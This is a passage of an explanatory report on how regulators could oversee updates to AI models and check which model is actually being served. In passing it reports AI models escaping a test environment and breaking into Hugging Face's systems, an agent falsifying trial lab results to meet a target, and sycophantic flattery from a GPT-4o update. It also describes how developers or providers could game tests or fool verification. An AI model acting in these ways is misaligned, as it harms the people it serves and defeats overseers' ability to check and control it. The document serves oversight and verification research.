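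Unlike a hash, the RXSWIN changes only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars can therefore have the same number and run different software. This would suit an AI regulator that didn't want a new approval for every small update. But the number depends on how the maker classifies each update. If the maker wrongly decides that a steering update doesn't affect the approval, the number stays the same and an inspector reading it will see nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the inspector would have to look at the register and question the decision.

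### The FDA's attempt to certify companies

British test houses and vehicle authorities still examine a product before it first goes on sale. Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA used its software precertification pilot to explore whether confidence in a company could replace part of that first review as well. Officials would assess a company's overall quality, give its products a shorter review and then monitor how they performed in use.

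The FDA chose nine participants in September 2017: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more companies or people the same questions.

The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two tests. In one, officials went back to devices they had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with the results of a company appraisal. They concluded that reviewers needed either just a statement that the company had passed or a full report on the appraisal. Summaries of medium length "prompted more questions than they answered". In the other test, officials were to review new devices as usual and compare the decisions with mock applications based on the appraisals,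 but they found few suitable devices.

Officials also collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance and sorted them into nine groups, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). They learned more from such data than from a company's written procedures. An AI regulator could ask for the same figures. OpenAI's withdrawals of updates to GPT-4o and o4-mini would count as rollbacks.

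The FDA ended the pilot mainly for legal reasons. It could formally use the new approach only for new types of device (De Novo requests). Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to later devices that claimed to be equivalent, even if their makers had never joined the pilot. It also couldn't make participants provide information that the law didn't already require. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned early on about the lack of legal authority and felt vindicated.

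Those problems are only weak evidence against certifying companies. A stronger reason for doubt is the agency's conclusion that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency couldn't yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which the appraisal alone would be enough. This was partly because officials began without fixed criteria and the results were too vague to support decisions. But some questions, such as whether an algorithm finds a particular disease, are about the device rather than the company.

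The FDA asked Congress for a new law, but the one that followed three months later covered PCCPs, not the certification of companies.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their processes. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspectors already work this way in banks, nuclear plants and meat production.

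Supporters of approving the process argue that testing a finished model is not enough. Earlier this year, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

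The first trials were small. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but couldn't question the model involved.

Larger arrangements followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and a place to work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

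| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models | Its own risk assessments; Anthropic can't veto them but can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
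| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Results for released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

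Outside assessors at OpenAI have less access than METR has at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report those decisions publicly and take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot that placed six people at OpenAI for four months.

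OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

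None of the tasks in the table checks updates to a model that customers already use. METR's work on OpenAI's training run comes closest, because METR can test checkpoints from different points in the run. The pledge that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September is broader. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes it as covering "training pipelines and processes", which could include how Anthropic sorts and tests its updates. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or "material" change, though someone would still have to decide which changes were material.

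### Whether a sound process yields sound versions

The argument for process approval is that a developer with good practices will usually make good updates, so a regulator learns more by examining those practices than by examining updates one at a time. The FDA based its pilot on this idea, and one of the pilot's premises was that careful and consistent development, monitoring and maintenance result in safe and effective software.

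A developer that tests every update and reverses the bad ones should, on average, release fewer bad versions than one that doesn't. But a good process can still let a bad version through, as Cursor found with Composer and Anthropic with Claude Code.

A defender of process approval could answer that both companies noticed and corrected their mistakes, and that a regulator should judge a process partly by how quickly it finds and reverses bad updates. This reply is fair when the harm is a few days of worse programming help, but much weaker when a single bad version could help someone make a weapon.

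A more practical objection is that the developer classifies its own changes. An outside test costs money and delays the release, so the developer has a reason to call a borderline update minor. Honest developers will also misclassify some changes, because a change that looks minor, like Grok's instructions on style, can still do harm.

Audits deal with part of this problem. Suppose a developer releases 400 updates in a year that it calls minor, and an auditor examines 25 of them at random. If 40 were really major, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one. If only eight were, the chance falls to about 41%. As with slot machines, random checks can easily miss a developer that cheats only on the few updates it most wants to release. The auditor should therefore also examine suspicious updates, such as those followed by a rise in complaints.

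The auditor also has to recognise when a change has been misclassified. A British test house can ask whether a change touched the random numbers or the game's mathematics, but AI auditors have no such standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make structured, standard claims about safety that an auditor could show to be true or false.

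One way round this would be to test whether updates classified as minor had only minor effects. Tern's auditor could take 20 of the year's minor updates and run the full set of 1,000 dangerous requests on each. If three of them changed the refusal rate by more than a percentage point, the regulator would know that its definition of "minor" was too loose, even if the developer had followed it. The developer would have to keep a working copy of every version, including its system prompt and filters.

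METR has questioned one of Anthropic's judgements about its own models. Anthropic's safety rules include an early-warning threshold for models that can speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold like this is much like deciding whether an update is major, and an outsider with good access came to a different view from the developer's.

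Readers can't check who was right. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The terms have still improved since an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), whose publication Anthropic had the right to block, though it made no redactions.

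An audit also needs enough people and some power over the company. METR's study of a single subject took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the study, but Gyges doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

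British gambling companies can't cancel their audits in this way, because breaking the Commission's technical requirements breaches their licences. Illinois has moved in that direction for AI with SB 315, which, as Charnock and colleagues note, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with its rules. Those rules require developers to publish a safety framework, but a developer that writes its own framework can decide how much it says about updates.

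## How small losses and test errors add up over many updates

A regulator could correctly find each of Tern's updates acceptable and still end the year with a model it would not have approved, because small permitted losses can add up to a large one. Tests also sometimes give wrong results, and the chance of at least one wrong result grows with every update.

### The non-inferiority margin

With a non-inferiority margin of m, a new version is acceptable if it scores no more than m below the reference version. Testers check this with a confidence interval, as with the intensive care monitor.

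The choice of reference version matters as much as the size of the margin. Suppose Tern refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and each new version is allowed to score up to one percentage point below a reference version. If the reference is the previous version, the refusal rate could fall to 97% after one update and 88% after ten. Tern would then answer 120 of every 1,000 dangerous requests instead of 20. If the reference is always the original version, the rate may not fall below 97%, however many updates there are.

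If the tests make no mistakes, ten updates can lose at most ten points. Many real updates would lose less or improve the model.

Medical researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can happen when one trial shows that drug B is almost as good as drug A, another shows that drug C is almost as good as drug B, and nobody compares C with A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo.

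Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined 174 trials of drugs and other treatments. They used simulations to estimate how often a treatment that passed would really be worse than the one it was tested against. For the median trial, the estimate was 56%, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse. "Worse" includes losses small enough for the margin to allow, but these losses add up when each new treatment becomes the standard for the next.

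### Errors over many tests

Suppose a developer submits 20 updates that are all unacceptable, and each test wrongly passes 5% of such updates. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one update passes is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

A test can wrongly approve a bad update only if a developer submits one, and few developers would submit 20 bad updates in a row. But a developer whose update fails may submit slight variations of it until one passes.

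A stricter test only delays the problem. With an error rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 10% after 20 bad updates and 63% after 200. At its quickest pace, Cursor would produce 200 versions in about six weeks. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes the same build-up of risk and proposes a single limit for a system's whole life. The simplest way to stay within such a limit is to divide the permitted error among the planned tests. For 20 tests and a total of 5%, each test is allowed 0.25%, but more good updates then fail.

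Some release rules are much weaker because they let an update through unless a test proves it worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which the new model's true score is 0.20 lower, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) is 0.10. The weaker rule releases this model 56% of the time, while a rule that requires proof of non-inferiority releases it less than 0.1% of the time. Small tests make the weaker rule easier to pass because they rarely prove that an update is worse. Cursor releases a checkpoint if its tests show no significant regression, which sounds like the weaker rule.

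### Six ways to approve updates

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated six policies for automatically approving updates. The software classified patients as ill or healthy, and they scored it on sensitivity and specificity. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

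The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first, the proposed updates slowly got worse. In the second, they improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. In the third, the developer kept retraining the model on a growing set of data.

| Policy | What it approves | Slow decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Growing data: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
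| Fixed | Only the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Every update | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | Updates acceptable against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | Updates acceptable against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | Updates acceptable against every approved version, with a limit on expected errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
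| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements raise the limit | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Bio-creep occurred under Reset in the first simulation. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Reset approved about nine updates, which left the final version about seven points worse on both measures.

Baseline prevented that decline but allowed another kind. In the second simulation the original model was poor, so Baseline kept accepting updates that were much worse than the version in use. Even comparing each update with both the original and the previous version, as the FDA recommends, can still let a model get worse. If the margin is one point and a model improves from 90% to 95%, it can then lose a point with each update until it reaches 89% and pass both comparisons every time.

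BAC ("bad approval count") avoids this problem by comparing each update with every version approved so far. In the example, it would reject the version that scored 93%, because an earlier one scored 95%. Each new test also uses part of an error budget, and that part becomes available again after a set period. BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the last proven improvement.

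This control delays improvements. In the third simulation, BAC approved about two updates and Blind approved 38. Both ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but BAC took longer to get there, so its average sensitivity over the whole run was almost ten points lower than Blind's. Fixed, a version lock that allows no updates, did far worse than either.

These results assume that the patients stay much the same and that new test data arrive in every round. When Feng and colleagues varied which of two models was better over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the original model. They concluded that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

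### Using the same test again

New test questions are expensive, especially if experts have to write them or grade the answers, so developers reuse old ones. Suppose Tern's regulator tells the developer which 20 of the 1,000 test requests Tern answered. The developer can train the next version to refuse those 20 and score 1,000 out of 1,000, even if Tern is no safer on any other request. This is harder if the regulator reports only the score, but the developer can still try many small changes and keep the ones that raise it, and some of those will have raised it by luck.

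A developer can learn about the test data even when told only whether each change passed or failed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tries to exploit this. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer proposed 50 changes, all tested on the same 100 cases, and whenever one passed, made further changes in the same direction. Each test had an error rate of 10%. The developer got at least one inferior version approved 75% of the time. By the end, the tests indicated that the model had improved, although it had got worse.

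Stricter thresholds prevent this, but the simplest version is very strict. Each proposal can depend on the earlier results, so 15 tests allow for 2<sup>15</sup> − 1 = 32,767 possible proposals, and dividing the permitted 10% error among them leaves about 0.0003% for each. In a simulation where most updates were good, this rule approved only two on average. Feng and colleagues raised the average to 4.5 by passing a successful update's share of the permitted error on to later tests. Their best method approved 5.5. Under it, the developer wrote down in advance how it would produce its updates, and those that resembled the plan were tested less strictly. A developer with a change control plan would already have much of this in writing.

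Ordinary developers may damage a test less than the simulated developer did. When researchers built new versions of two widely used image tests, models scored 3 to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% lower on the new ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), most of the drop comes from differences between the old and new images rather than from years of reuse. This is good evidence that reuse doesn't always ruin a test, but these tests contain at least 10,000 images each, and few medical or safety tests are that large.

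Limited reporting matters more when a test has many parts. The theory in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) implies that a leaderboard with a few fixed criteria needs only slightly more questions as submissions increase. With more criteria, the number of questions may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions would need ten times as many questions. If a regulator gave Tern's developer separate scores for weapons, fraud and self-harm, its test would therefore become unreliable after fewer submissions than if it gave a single result.

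Fresh data remain the safest remedy, but developers can choose among candidate versions with old data and save the new data for the final decision. In tests reported in *BRIDGE* (2026), rules that kept these two steps separate accepted false improvements at most 3% of the time. Testers can also save work by grading only the questions on which the old and new versions disagree, the idea behind *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026). If both versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so grading it can't show which is better.

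### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

An update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests before its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

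Before the release, OpenAI's tests of skills and behaviour had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

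The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider this kind of interaction in an Impact Assessment. A non-inferiority rule wouldn't have stopped the update, because nobody had set a margin for flattery.

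Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a release. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to try updates on volunteers first. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said it would announce even subtle updates.

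Flattery may also have grown gradually. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but its account includes no flattery scores for them.

### Regressions between versions of language models

An update can raise a model's average score and still make it fail questions it used to answer correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such failure a "negative flip". One model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth chose the howler monkey after an update. In their five main comparisons, all between successive versions of small open models, each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. But on one programming test, every new version failed at least 8% of the problems that the old version had solved. Sheng and Lu had switched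 off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so that doesn't explain the flips.

They also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would show which answers an update was likely to break. No sign worked for every task and every update, so a tester can't safely check only the answers that seem at risk.

Totals can hide negative flips in safety tests too. The old and new versions of Tern might each refuse 980 requests, even though the new version answers 15 requests about weapons that the old one refused and refuses 15 about picking locks that the old one answered.

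Regressions can also affect the measuring tool. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared language models' grades of search results with people's. With the same instructions, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade 56% of the time on one set of data, and the newer GPT-5 mini only 36%. Under a different grading method, the same change of model improved the match from 39% to 45%. If Tern's testers used a model as a judge and the judge's developer updated it, Tern's score could change even if Tern had not. To compare a new version of Tern with the original, testers need to keep the old judge or regrade both versions with the new one.

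The clearest evidence on safety comes from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which gave models 40 tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to meet a target. In one task, a model had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial, found only 30 who were eligible, and falsified the laboratory results of 25 others. The paper also compared newer models with their predecessors in nine product families. The rate of serious misconduct had risen in four families and fallen in five, but only two of the changes were too large to be due to chance. Both were increases, from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 and from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 between the two GPT models, so that increase could have come in one jump or in smaller steps. Other language models judged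 the misconduct, and no person checked their verdicts.

The trend across the industry is more encouraging. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that, among 72 models, newer ones tended to break safety rules less often, though progress was uneven in the Gemini and Qwen families. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusals differ less between generations of one family than between families. An old evaluation therefore gives a reasonable first estimate for the next version, but the increases in the Grok and GPT families show that this estimate can be badly wrong.

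### What general-purpose models lack

A non-inferiority test needs an agreed measure of harm. Diagnostic software can be judged on sensitivity and specificity, but chat models have no agreed equivalent. Refusal rate is a poor substitute, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than earlier ones. A regulator who looked only at refusals would count that as a loss, even if the older models had been refusing harmless questions.

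A good update is also more likely to fail at least one test when there are many measures. Suppose a regulator sets 50 measures, on topics including weapons and flattery, and a good update has a 90% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, the update passes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. To avoid rejecting nearly every good update, the regulator would have to let gains on some measures offset losses on others. It would then have to decide how much each kind of failure matters, for example how many wrong answers about tax are as bad as one useful answer about explosives.

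The version used for comparison also needs good evidence behind it. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that showing that a new treatment is no worse than a standard one is useful only if the standard is well established. A drug usually becomes the standard after trials have measured its effect on patients, but Tern became the standard by refusing 980 of 1,000 test requests, and nobody has measured how much it harms its users.

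## Proving which model is running: hashes, secure hardware and proofs

Tern's regulator approved one set of weights on 1 March. If a user gets an answer from Tern a month later, three claims must be true for that answer to have come from the approved weights:

- The file in the developer's storage is the one the testers evaluated.
- The machine serving the user has loaded that file.
- The answer came from the model on that machine.

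Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, the developer could keep the approved file on a disk but run a cheaper model, or run the approved model on most machines but send a tenth of the requests to a different model.

### The file: hashing and signing weights

Hashing a one-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 500 seconds, or 50 seconds if ten machines each hash a tenth of it. Even at Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, hashing on one machine would take less than 3% of the time between versions.

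A hash doesn't show who vouches for the file, so publishers add a digital signature. The publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program hashes every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the whole manifest. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if someone alters the manifest, the signature check fails.

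The signature shows who published the model and that the files haven't changed since, but not that anyone tested them. A regulator could itself sign the manifest after the evaluation to confirm that the files were tested, but users would then have to trust the regulator to keep its key safe.

The standard is still new. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write it, lists NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle among the sites adopting it. In October 2025, the software that implements the standard, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was labelled "alpha", meaning an early version.

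Signatures work well when the person checking has the file. Tern's weights are secret, so the developer would have to compute the hash. This check would have the same weakness as a slot machine that hashes itself.

### The machine: attestation

Attestation gets round this by giving the job to a security chip that the developer's software can't control. The chip belongs to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted and which the rest of the computer can't read or alter. The process goes roughly like this:

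1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip records the results, which engineers call measurements.
2. The protected part of the machine creates a new pair of encryption keys.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the new public key. Its signing key never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
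5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights so that only this machine can read them. The machine decrypts and hashes them, and stops if the hash is not the approved one.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this process to connect an evaluation with the model in service. The developer sends encrypted weights to a protected machine, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and the code that grades the answers. The machine runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed report that links it to the hashes of the model and the test. The report goes into a public log. Later, a machine that serves users looks up the report and does not start if its model has a different hash. Each answer comes with another signed report, which links the model, its test result, the user's prompt and the answer. The system therefore supports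 all three claims, as long as the hardware is sound.

Tern's lower-precision copy has a different hash from the approved weights. A protected machine can also make this copy and sign a statement that it came from the approved weights, so nobody could slip in other changes during the conversion. The statement doesn't show that the copy behaves like the original, so the regulator might still want a short test.

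The prototype was slow, mainly because it ran on Amazon machines without graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. Generating 100,000 tokens with a small Llama model cost $5.80 on the protected machine, $2.61 on an ordinary machine with the same number of processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. Protection roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by another 22. The protected machine produced 1.84 tokens a second and the GPU 202. If Tern gave 200-token answers to the regulator's 1,000 requests, the test would take about 30 hours on the protected machine and 17 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times.

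Such GPUs are now in commercial use. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The service originally ran only on Apple's own chips, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that it was being extended to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. NVIDIA confirms that its protected GPUs are running there.

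Apple publishes the measurements of all the software on these machines in a log, and nobody can remove an entry without others noticing. A user's device encrypts a request only for machines whose attested measurements match an entry. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days so outside researchers can inspect it. An AI regulator could keep a similar log of only approved versions, and apps could refuse to send requests to machines running anything else. Apple's log exists to protect privacy, though, and its entries don't refer to safety tests.

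### Whom attestation requires people to trust

The verifier has to trust the company that made the chip. For its original service, Apple makes the chips, signs the software and runs the machines. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, concluded that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". In Google's data centres, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak users' data. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, also provides attestation there independently of Google. Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

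Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers lets people choose which report to believe, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could expose the weights and the test questions.

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware. These attacks matter more for approval than for privacy. The hardware protects users well against hackers on the internet, who can't touch the machine, but Tern's regulator is checking the developer, which may own the building where the machine is kept. Apple guards against tampering by taking high-resolution images of the components, sealing each server and having an outside observer monitor the checks on arrival. A regulator would need similar precautions, or its own inspectors, for any developer it didn't trust.

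Attestation also doesn't show that the approved software works properly, so it could have missed the server bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025.

### The answer: running a sample again

An honest developer will often fail a test that reruns a prompt on the approved model and checks whether it gives the same answer word for word. Models usually choose words with some randomness, and even without it, rounding can change the result.

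Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it gets 1.004 each time and rounds it to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A server changes the order according to how many other requests it is handling. This usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

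*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The lab also showed how to write the calculations so that the answer no longer depends on how many other requests are being processed. With this deterministic inference, the same model, software and type of chip always give the same answer, so a single mismatch shows that something has changed. Anthropic couldn't rely on exact matches across its whole service because it runs Claude on three companies' chips.

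When exact matches are impossible, a verifier can compare the model's internal calculations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint with each answer. For every 32 tokens, the fingerprint records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, compressed into 258 bytes. It uses the largest numbers because rounding disturbs them least. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the approved model and checks that the numbers match within set limits. This is much quicker than generating the answer, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

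In tests on a few small and medium-sized models, TOPLOC made no mistakes in detecting a different model, a different numerical precision or an altered prompt, including one that told the model to praise tacos. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with the help of untrusted computers, used TOPLOC to check answers up to 100 times faster than the computers could generate them, and penalised failures. The method can also check a random sample of answers, which makes cheating on any answer risky because nobody knows in advance which ones will be checked.

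TOPLOC's fingerprint shows that the approved model processed the answer, but not that it generated it. A dishonest provider could generate the text with a cheap model and then run the approved model over it once to get a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues also expect small fine-tunes to be much harder to detect than a change of model.

Karvonen and colleagues close the loophole by controlling the randomness. A model gives every possible next word a score. The server adds a random number to each score and picks the word with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence, so a verifier with the seed can repeat the choice. In their experiments, more than 98% of the words matched exactly. When a word doesn't match, the verifier compares the total for its own choice with the total for the provider's. Rounding is a likely explanation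 if the totals are 5.20 and 5.19, but not if they are 5.20 and 3.10.

A single mismatch is weak evidence, so the verifier averages scores over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a model whose weights had been cut to four bits each. It took 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a subtler shortcut, which stored part of the model's working memory less precisely. With one Qwen model on mixed hardware, the basic method missed a slight increase in randomness and a simulated bug that occasionally chose between the top two tokens at random, but other ways of combining the scores could detect them.

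This costs the provider nothing extra, but the verifier needs the weights, the seeds and an honest sample of real traffic. To ensure the sample is honest, the developer would have to record every request and let the regulator choose afterwards which to check. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's misrouting bug did at first, a random sample of 300 requests would have about a 91% chance of including at least one affected request.

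### The answer: mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that, like a hash, ties it to those weights. It then turns the calculation behind an answer into a very large set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment at a few random points. If the developer had cheated anywhere, the check would almost certainly fail. For one recent system, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the chance of a false proof passing the main interactive check at 2<sup>−103</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>31</sup>.

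Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. zkLLM (2024) needed more than 13 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic and Solberg each published a faster system. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company has since open-sourced.

| System | Largest model | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights? |
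|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass through the model | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |

The times cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The FlashProve time comes from *Maverick* (2026), which also reports that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. FlashProve is faster in batches of 24, handling about 111 tokens a second, or roughly nine seconds per 1,024 tokens.

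Making a proof still takes far more computing than giving the answer. Solberg found that proving took 41 to 50 times as long as answering for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times in earlier systems. Proving every answer would be prohibitively expensive for a large chat service. Proving one in 1,000 at Sable's rate would add only 4 or 5% to the computing. This would work only if the developer couldn't predict which answers the regulator would choose.

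Methods that need less computation prove less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random selection of a model's layers, the stages through which a calculation passes, and has run once on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. A provider that substituted a different model would have changed nearly every layer, so almost any selection would expose it. If it had altered one layer out of 80, a check of eight would have a 10% chance of finding it. The system in *Maverick* (not the Llama model of the same name) has the user's own computer check the server's large multiplications. The user stores 3.3 gigabytes for a model of about 400 gigabytes, and the server does no extra work.

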